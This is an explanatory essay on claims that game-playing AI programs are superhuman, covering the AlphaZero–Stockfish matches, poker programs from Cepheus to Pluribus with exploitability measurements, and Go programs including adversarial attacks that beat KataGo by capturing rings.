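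AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. To choose a move, the program simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each simulation favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The program then usually plays the move it has explored most.

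AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns by self-play, with no chess knowledge supplied by DeepMind except the rules. After each game, training moves the network's estimates of the result closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The improved network then makes the next search better.

According to the preprint, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers that this figure was "highly misleading" because of the hardware. DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as the 5,000 did in four hours. The full training run took nine hours and used 44 million games.

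### The 100 games against Stockfish

In the December 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of its 50 with white and three of its 50 with black, and drew the other 72. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, AlphaZero would have had about a one in 270 million chance of winning all 28 decisive games. Because luck was not a serious explanation, critics looked at the match conditions.

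Doggers prints Romstad's objections in full. Romstad objected that the match gave each program exactly one minute per move, even though Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into programming it to decide when to spend extra time. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) raises the same problem and notes that nearly all competitions give each player a total amount of time for the game. Romstad also objected that the Stockfish version was a year old, that it ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had tested properly, and that it had far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined.

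Others complained that Stockfish had no opening book, a library of prepared first moves, and no endgame tablebases, which give perfect play when few pieces remain. Chess for All Ages (2018), a chess blog, checked this against the preprint. The preprint says that Stockfish normally uses both, but its description of the match settings mentions neither.

Nakamura dismissed the result for another reason, saying that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop. This mixed up training and play, since AlphaZero had trained on thousands of chips but played on one machine with four. Few laptops could run Stockfish's 64 search threads, either. Still, Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and the two programs did use such different hardware that nobody could say what an equal match would be.

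### The second test

A year later DeepMind published a larger test in *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, changed most of the conditions that critics had complained about. Readers can compare the main matches directly using the paper and its supplementary material, which the Chess Programming Wiki summarises.

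| | December 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44, as in the 2016 computer championship |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | None mentioned | Up to six pieces |
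| Opening book | None mentioned | None, but used in an extra match |
| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

The new conditions addressed the objections about time, memory, threads and tablebases. To address two more, DeepMind ran separate matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won both by a large margin. It also won a match that used the openings of the 2016 computer championship, although both programs lost more games because many of these openings favour one side.

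McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, judged the test conclusive but noted two remaining doubts. The newly released Stockfish 10 might have done better, and the two programs ran on different hardware. The *Science* paper compares one of AlphaZero's chips to a high-end graphics card, and ChessBase points out that a card with similar performance cost about $1,200. AlphaZero used four of these chips, so it didn't need a supercomputer to play, but there is still no agreed way to compare them with Stockfish's 44 processor cores.

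Handicap matches narrow the doubt about whether AlphaZero won because of its hardware. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but lost with a thirtieth, so even a tenfold advantage in computing power would not explain its victory. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so with a tenth of the time, AlphaZero won while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

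The original objections were still partly right, because AlphaZero's advantage shrank. It scored 64% in the first match, a lead of 100 Elo points, and 57.45% in the second, a lead of about 52. ChessBase reported a 104-point lead in the second match and called the result roughly the same, but this doesn't fit the score. Romstad had predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Since DeepMind changed several conditions at once, nobody can tell how much each of them had handicapped Stockfish.

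### What AlphaZero's win established

*AlphaZero*, DeepMind's 2018 announcement, calls the program the strongest player in history at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The evidence for chess was good at the time, at least for play against other leading programs, but it showed average results rather than the worst case. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders couldn't train an opponent to look for its weaknesses, as researchers later did with Go programs.

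The announcement also describes AlphaZero as a single system that taught itself three games. DeepMind used the same method each time but trained a separate network for each game, so the network trained on chess couldn't play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, which is true of the learning method. DeepMind acknowledged that AI systems that master a specific skill often fail when the task changes slightly.

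AlphaZero's lead over the public programs didn't last. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that volunteers might pool their computers to train an open-source program of the same kind. Volunteers soon did, and their program, Leela Chess Zero, beat Stockfish in the final of the main computer championship in 2019. In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept the fast alpha-beta search it had used against AlphaZero but added a small neural network to score positions, an idea AlphaZero had also used. Stockfish has won most of the major computer championships since then and is now the strongest chess program.

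## Poker: solved games, beaten professionals and exploitable programs

In January 2015, four researchers announced that they had solved a form of poker that people play for money. Two years later, two programs beat professionals at a much larger form of the game, and in 2019 another program beat professionals at six-player tables. Researchers also measured how badly some strong poker programs could lose, which has rarely been done for games this large.

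In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. At each turn, a player can give up the hand (fold), match the current bet (call) or increase it (raise). To start the betting, one player must put in the big blind and another the small blind, which is half as large.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand). In a two-player game, someone who folds every hand alternates between losing the big blind and the small blind, an average loss of 750 mbb per hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable winning margin.

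### What "essentially solved" meant

Heads-up limit hold'em is poker for two players ("heads-up") in which the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises ("limit"). *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) claims more in its title than in its abstract, which describes the game as "essentially weakly solved". Their program, Cepheus, plays a close approximation of a Nash equilibrium, so a perfect opponent could still win a little from it.

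In an extended version with the same title, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain how little would count as solved. Imagine an opponent who plays the best response to Cepheus for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so to show with 95% confidence that the winnings weren't luck, the opponent would have to win at least

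1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds, or 1 mbb, per hand.

Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand, just under the threshold. In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling says that even such an opponent "cannot be certain they are actually winning". By the same figures, however, a perfect opponent would be ahead after 70 years about 94% of the time, though the lead would be large enough to rule out luck in fewer than half of those lifetimes.

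Still, the 0.986 is tiny, and it is a true worst case because a computer calculated it from the complete strategy. The calculation also proved that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand. Cepheus's record against people is much weaker evidence of its strength. It won 170 mbb per hand over 3.6 million hands against visitors to its website, but most of them quit before finishing a single 100-hand match.

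Cepheus's developers also used it to test older programs. Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, lost 22 mbb per hand to Cepheus but would have lost 235 to an opponent playing the best possible strategy against it. Hyperborean, a 2009 program, did slightly better against Cepheus, losing 19, but was much more exploitable and would have lost 441 to its own worst-case opponent.

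### Counterfactual regret minimization

Cepheus learned its strategy through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization, and most strong poker programs since have used some version of it. For every action at every decision point, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more it would have won by always choosing that action there than by playing as it did.

Suppose a player facing a bet begins by folding, calling and raising a third of the time each. Against the opponent's current strategy, folding would lose 3 chips on average, calling would win 1 and raising would win 2. The mixture is therefore worth (−3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 0, and the regrets are −3 for folding, 1 for calling and 2 for raising.

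On the next pass, the program drops actions with negative regret and chooses the others in proportion to their regret, so it calls a third of the time and raises two thirds. But the opponent has been learning too, and raising now loses 2 chips, while calling wins 1. The mixture is worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−2) = −1. Folding was 2 chips worse than the mixture, calling 2 better and raising 1 worse, which brings the total regrets to −5, 3 and 1. The program will now call three quarters of the time and raise one quarter.

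The program repeats this at every decision point, for both players. "Counterfactual" refers to the results of actions the player didn't take, which the program can work out because it knows both strategies. Over many passes, the average regret per pass shrinks towards zero. Once it is small, neither player could have won much more by using any other fixed strategy, so in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

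Cepheus used a faster variant that resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can return to the mixture as soon as it does well, without first offsetting a large negative total. The computation took 1,579 passes and 68.5 days on 200 computers.

### Why the solution did not extend to no-limit poker

Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.4 × 10^13 after merging those that differ only in ways that don't affect strategy, such as which suit is which. Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to 11 terabytes.

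In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of chips up to everything they have. The version researchers use gives each player 200 big blinds at the start of each hand and has over 10^160 decision points. No computer could go through them even once, so Cepheus's method could not solve this game, no matter how efficient the compression.

Until about 2017, developers therefore solved a smaller game and used its solution to play the real one. This method, called abstraction, comes in two forms.

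Card abstraction groups similar hands and treats them as identical. A king-high flush plays much like a queen-high flush, so a program may store a single strategy for both. This saves a lot of memory, but the program then plays both hands the same way even when the difference matters.

Bet abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot and the whole pot. If the opponent bets some other amount, the program rounds it to a size it has a strategy for. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but the right reply to a bet of $150 may be quite different from the right reply to $100 or $200. An opponent can look for bets that the program rounds badly.

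### How local best response measures a program's weaknesses

Nobody could calculate the exploitability of no-limit programs, so developers compared them in an annual competition. In 2016, the three best programs finished within 24 mbb per hand of each other in their individual matches. To find out how close such programs were to equilibrium, Lisý and Bowling built an attacker called local best response, which plays ordinary hands against a program but can look up how the program would act with any cards.

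The attacker doesn't see the program's cards. It starts by treating all of the program's possible two-card hands as equally likely, apart from those that contain a card the attacker holds itself. After each action by the program, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new probability of a hand ∝ old probability × chance that the program takes this action with that hand.

If the program always raises with one hand and raises a tenth of the time with another, a raise makes the first hand ten times as likely as the second. The attacker can calculate these probabilities exactly because they know the program's exact strategy.

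To choose its own action, the attacker looks only one step ahead. It assumes that the program will either fold immediately or that both players will stop betting and compare hands at the end. If w is the attacker's chance of winning that comparison, calling is worth

w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.

For a bet or raise, the attacker adds up the probabilities of the hands that would fold. Call this f. It then works out its chance w′ of beating the remaining hands. Adding b chips beyond the cost of calling is worth

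f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + b)].

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no bet to call, and the attacker would win 55% of the time if both sides checked. Checking is then worth 5.5 chips. If a 10-chip bet would make the program fold 40% of the time, and the attacker would beat the program's remaining hands 45% of the time, betting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips, so the attacker bets. It makes this calculation for every bet size available to it, and folds if no action is worth more than zero.

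The attacker looks only one step ahead. A true best response would usually win more, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The gap between what local best response wins and the most that could be won can be large or small, depending on how local best response plays. Against a program that calls every bet, the best strategy is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything when ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was the favorite. When Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two rounds, it won 49.

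The table gives the most that local best response won from each program under any of the settings they tried.

| Program | Loss to local best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot, second in 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1, third in 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

All four programs used card abstraction, and each lost over four times as much as a player who folds every hand. No one could have inferred this from the differences between the leading programs, which were under 24. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to card abstraction. The attacker won 4,020 from Slumbot using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which Slumbot almost certainly had strategies for and didn't need to round to another size.

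They did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its developers couldn't take part before the deadline. They guessed that it was also highly exploitable, since it used a simplified strategy to fit the competition's storage limit.

These numbers show that the programs were far from the equilibrium their developers had been trying to approximate. A professional might not have been able to win 3,000 mbb per hand from them, because a person at the table has to infer a program's strategy from a limited number of hands, whereas the attacker could look it up.

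Lisý and Bowling also found that an attack can fail even when the program is exploitable. They tested a program that used no card abstraction and considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. When the attacker used the same bets, it lost 536 mbb per hand, although an exact best response using those bets would have won 90. With more bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403.

### DeepStack

In 2015, a team of professionals beat Claudico, a no-limit program, by 91 mbb per hand. Late the next year, DeepStack beat professionals. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does not store a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it works out a new strategy for its current situation and uses it for that action only.

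To do this, it stores the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to win with each possible hand. It then uses counterfactual regret minimization to find a strategy for the next few actions that keeps the opponent within those limits. A neural network, trained on millions of random poker situations, estimates what each hand is worth beyond that point. This cuts the calculation to about 10 million decision points, which a single graphics card can handle in under five seconds.

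Moravčík and colleagues prove that this method comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium, given an accurate network and enough computation. The proof doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, because, for speed, the program considered only a few bet sizes for each player.

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. They played 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Because luck affects poker so much, the 95% confidence interval was ±220 thousandths.

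To narrow the margin of error, the researchers used a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much the luck of each card and the program's own random choices affected the result, then subtracts those amounts. The corrections average out to zero, so they favor neither side. The adjusted result was 486 ± 40 mbb per hand. Reaching that precision without AIVAT would have taken about 30 times as many hands. The most successful human player had finished 515 mbb per hand ahead, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead of him by 70, a margin too small to be statistically significant.

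DeepStack's overall margin was far too large to be luck, but its size raises doubts about how strong the opponents were. Anyone who described themselves as a professional could take part, and only the top three received prizes. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for, and two of them lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than they would have lost by folding every time. The results showed that DeepStack could beat professionals, but not that it could beat the best heads-up players.

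Local best response lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack under every setting. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated attack, and they say explicitly that they haven't shown it to be flawless.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues built their own copy of DeepStack. Local best response couldn't exploit the copy either, losing to it by 536 mbb per hand. But the copy lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40. That margin isn't quite large enough to rule out luck, and the copy may have differed from the original. Still, resisting local best response evidently doesn't guarantee that a program will beat one, such as Slumbot, that loses thousands of mbb per hand to it.

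### Libratus

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The four shared a prize pool of $200,000, most of which depended on their results. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each player individually. If hands are independent, the p-value is 0.0002, so luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches.

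Libratus began with what Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, a strategy for a simplified game. It followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where it used no card abstraction. From the third round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

A program that recalculates its strategy for part of a poker game can become easier to exploit, because the opponent may have played differently from what the program expects. To guard against this, Libratus let the imaginary opponent in its calculation choose, with each possible hand, between playing on and taking the amount the blueprint would have given it. The program then looked for a strategy that made playing on no better than taking the money. In one smaller game where Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly, recalculating with this safeguard reduced it from 41 to 10 mbb per hand. Recalculating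 without the safeguard raised it to 397.

Much of Libratus's strength came from the recalculation. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by a statistically insignificant 8 mbb per hand, while the full program won by 63.

Libratus also changed during the match. In the first betting round it still rounded unfamiliar bets, and its opponents looked for sizes that it handled badly. Each night, the program selected about three of the bet sizes they had used most, favoring those furthest from any size already in its blueprint. It calculated replies to these exact sizes and added them to the blueprint for the next day.

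Libratus's nightly repairs make its win harder to interpret. Twenty days and 30,000 hands each gave the professionals a much better chance to find weaknesses than DeepStack's opponents had. But a weakness they found one day could be gone the next, so the match can't show how they would have done against a fixed version. People also correct their mistakes between sessions. And the repairs should work against other players too, because they didn't rely on guesses about these four. The win is good evidence that Libratus, with its repairs, was better than top specialists.

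Libratus's win over professionals is weaker evidence about how it would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in smaller games. They also withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money, so outsiders couldn't train such an opponent against the program.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

Most people play no-limit hold'em with more than two at the table. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game, and *Science* introduced the 2019 paper with the line "AI now masters six-player poker".

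Pluribus again began with a blueprint from self-play, which took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time. During play, it searched a few moves ahead. At the end of each line of play, it assumed that every remaining player could finish the hand in one of four ways: by following the blueprint, or by following a version of it that folded more, called more or raised more. A strategy that depended on opponents behaving in one particular way would do badly in this search, because they could switch to another.

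Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, a single copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand after adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25. The p-value was 0.028, so a break-even program would do at least this well in about 3% of such experiments.

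In the other, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each, and Pluribus won an average of 32 mbb per hand (standard error 15, p = 0.014). Its lead over Ferguson alone, 25 mbb per hand with a standard error of 20, was not statistically significant. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they couldn't coordinate against the human.

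The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test only whether Pluribus was winning. A standard two-sided 95% interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero. Neither experiment is overwhelming evidence alone, but both favor Pluribus. If it had been breaking even in each, results at least this good in both would have occurred only about once in 2,500 tries.

Even a perfect estimate of the win rate wouldn't show how Pluribus would do against opponents who had studied it. Its strategy was fixed, so a weakness found on the first day would still have been there on the twelfth. Brown and Sandholm take the steady win rate as a sign that the professionals didn't find one. But the professionals played an average of only about 3,800 hands each, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents. The data are also too noisy to show whether the professionals became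 moderately better at playing against Pluribus. The difference between its win rates in the first and second halves of the match would have a standard error of about 50 mbb per hand, so its whole advantage could have disappeared without showing clearly in the results.

The test was short, and no theorem shows that the program would keep winning. Counterfactual regret minimization is guaranteed to approach equilibrium only with two players, and even equilibrium play does not guarantee against losing at a six-player table. Brown and Sandholm judged the program by whether it consistently beat elite professionals, so their claim depends on who the opponents were and how long they had to adapt.

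In a note to the same paper, Brown and Sandholm point out that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II after gaining experience against them. They suggest this may have happened because the training methods didn't guarantee an equilibrium, a guarantee Pluribus also lacked.

Libratus can reasonably be called superhuman, since it beat leading specialists over a long match. The same claim about Pluribus is plausible, but the evidence is thinner. Its experiments support the narrower claim that it could win money from excellent players who had little time to study it.

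### Poker programs since Pluribus

The annual competition ended in 2018, and its last winner, Slumbot, became the usual opponent for new programs. Zarick and colleagues improved on DeepStack's method and beat Slumbot by 176 mbb per hand in 2020. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) that their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. Researchers now use GTO Wizard AI to test language models, which still lose to it. The best-performing model in Li, Wang and Huang's *PokerSkill* (2026) lost by 57 mbb per hand while using rules written by expert players.

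Provost and colleagues call GTO Wizard AI superhuman and say its exploitability is close to zero. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but the paper doesn't measure the program's exploitability. A large win over Slumbot is not a substitute for that measurement, especially since the 2016 version of Slumbot had serious weaknesses.

Other forms of poker may lack a good opponent for testing. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a language model for three-player tournaments in which players have few chips. Its developers knew of no strong program for that format, so they tested it in two-player games against Slumbot, which is designed for games in which each player has 200 big blinds.

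Strong players now learn from programs. Nate Silver writes in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* that computers are better than people at poker "to a strong first approximation", and that solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies, have revolutionized how people play. The professionals who lost to Libratus and Pluribus would face better-prepared opponents today, and the two programs might too. But Brown and Sandholm never released the code for either program, so other researchers can't arrange a rematch.

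## Go: AlphaGo's victory, the later exploits and the 2026 handicap match

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, by three games to none. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders had no chance to search it for weaknesses, as with Libratus and Pluribus. KataGo, a later and stronger program, is free to download. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that played Go very badly but beat KataGo almost every time. In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who received a two-stone handicap in every game.

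In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them.

### How AlphaGo worked

The search methods that had succeeded in chess did badly in Go. A Go player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so the tree of possible moves grows much faster. Programmers also had no good formula for scoring a position. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but the worth of a Go stone depends on whether the stones around it will survive, and that may take dozens of moves to settle.

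DeepMind used neural networks instead of a formula. The first network learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions in online games, and then improved through self-play. The second learned from self-play games to estimate which side would win from a position. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead mainly along the moves the first network rated highly. It judged the positions it reached by combining the second network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end.

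Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could substitute for such a deep search.

### The matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind's first *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, appeared in January 2016. The program's best result against a person was then a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion, who was well below the world's top players. The match that made the claim of mastery believable took place two months later.

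In *8 years later*, Lee recalls that he took the match for a casual experiment and expected an easy victory. He lost the first three games. In the fourth, his move 78 was an unexpected play in the middle of AlphaGo's territory, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but that its estimate of its own chances fell only around move 87. Lee won that game and lost the fifth. Fortune ran the Reuters story on his win under the headline *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016).

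A 4–1 score is weak evidence by itself, because luck can decide such a short match, but the later results were much stronger. Around the new year of 2017, an improved AlphaGo won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie in all three games. In October, DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

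These results justified calling AlphaGo superhuman but did not rule out serious weaknesses. In Lee's fourth game, it had already misjudged a position for several moves while its own estimates showed no sign of trouble. Only DeepMind could investigate how common such positions were.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and volunteers have trained it further since. It learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, but with far less computing power. Jang credits it with a 40-fold cut in the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch.

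The case for calling KataGo superhuman was partly indirect. Wang and colleagues point out that it had beaten another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. An equally matched player would win 20 games in a row about once in a million tries, so ELF OpenGo was clearly better than those professionals. Extending this conclusion to KataGo assumes that a program that beats ELF OpenGo would also beat the people ELF OpenGo beat. This is usually a safe assumption, and with enough search KataGo was much stronger than ELF OpenGo.

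To attack KataGo, Wang and colleagues trained a second program of the same general kind. Both sides learn in ordinary self-play, but here the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and was the only side to learn, using its own moves. It could therefore specialise completely in exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

The attacker also searched differently. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it ran the position through KataGo's own network and used the move that came out. Programs that look ahead normally assume that an opponent would choose the same moves they would, which would have misled the attacker because KataGo plays nothing like it. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, so it had no more access than anyone who runs a copy of KataGo at home.

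The attacker started from random moves, so against a strong version of KataGo it would have lost every game whatever it tried, and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore began with weak early versions, which KataGo's developers had published, and switched to a stronger one each time the attacker won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search further ahead. The attacker's network also learned to predict things like who would end up owning each point of the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

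### The first attack and the scoring rule

The first attacker exploited the way Go is scored at the end of the game. A game ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them if play continued, and remove them before counting. Computers need a rule that requires no agreement. Under the rules KataGo trained with, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

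The attacker fenced off one corner and scattered hopeless stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed as if the game were over. The attacker passed too, which ended the game, and its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring the areas around them. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-center graphics card, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

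Go players objected that this was a win on a technicality. Under the scoring rules that people use, KataGo had won easily, and these games gave no sign that it misjudged fights between living stones. The attackers could fairly reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to use them, so it did lose the game it was playing. But a reader who heard that a program had "beaten KataGo at Go" would not have expected the win to depend on which scoring rules were used.

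The attack was also easy to stop. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. A much slower version of the attacker, which simulated KataGo's search exactly, still won 88%. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside completely safe territory, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play, where it won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, a gap of about 30 Elo points.

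The researchers explain on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that they added the patch to force their program to find "a more interesting attack", and the program found one.

### The cyclic attack on the board

Stones of one color that are adjacent along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and if the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group with two separate enclosed holes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Much of the skill in Go is judging early whether a group can make two such holes, or capture nearby stones, before its liberties run out.

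The second attacker lures KataGo into building a ring. It first leaves a small group of its own stones where KataGo can surround them. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed loop. The attacker then places stones around the outside of the loop, often between moves in other parts of the board. KataGo's ring now has enemy stones both inside and outside it, and its liberties are limited.

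At this stage KataGo could usually save the ring with a few ordinary moves, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker fills the liberties one by one until it captures the whole ring, a loss too large for KataGo to recover from. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

A person who knows the rules can follow the position by counting the ring's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. KataGo's difficulty seems to be specific to closed rings. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or left a gap. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. One proposed explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone,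 so in a ring it counts the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimates the group's safety.

### Win rates, and how much search helps

This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program playing at a superhuman 4,096 visits per move. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help. Training it took 2,223 days on a single V100 GPU, or about six years, which was 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

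Letting KataGo search much further reduced the losses but didn't prevent them. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% at ten million, though with so few games the true figure at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits is over 2,000 times as many as 4,096, and a single move at that setting takes more than an hour on a good home computer. KataGo probably still loses because the danger lies many moves ahead and the network scores the ring as safe, so the search spends little effort on the moves that would reveal the problem until it is too late.

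Timbers and colleagues had earlier used a related method to train an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero at Go. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues, whose own attack beat a superhuman system, estimate that the copy at 800 visits was at least as good as a top-200 professional but not necessarily superhuman.

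The attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search kept predicting KataGo's replies, but these programs played differently. Any wins against them are remarkable for an opponent that loses to amateurs, but the attack is not a reliable way to beat them.

### People who copied the attack, and people who beat the attacker

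The method transferred better when a human used it than when the program did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help during play. On the public Go server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* cites a *Financial Times* report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

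Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional with that lead would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

The attacking program is otherwise a terrible Go player. A human amateur beat it, and so did novices on KGS when the researchers put it there for a month. The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo in ordinary play beats the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some theorists had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger. That may be true of players who are trying to play well, but the attacker was built only to beat KataGo.

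KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals and amateurs had used it to practice and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. The cyclic attack was therefore hard to discover but, once published, fairly easy to copy.

### Three attempts at a defense

The weakness looked easy to fix, because a novice can learn to avoid it from a few sentences and a program can practice against as many examples as its developers like. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against a frozen copy of each defended program.

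KataGo's developers used the simplest defense. Since December 2022, they have started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100 days, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

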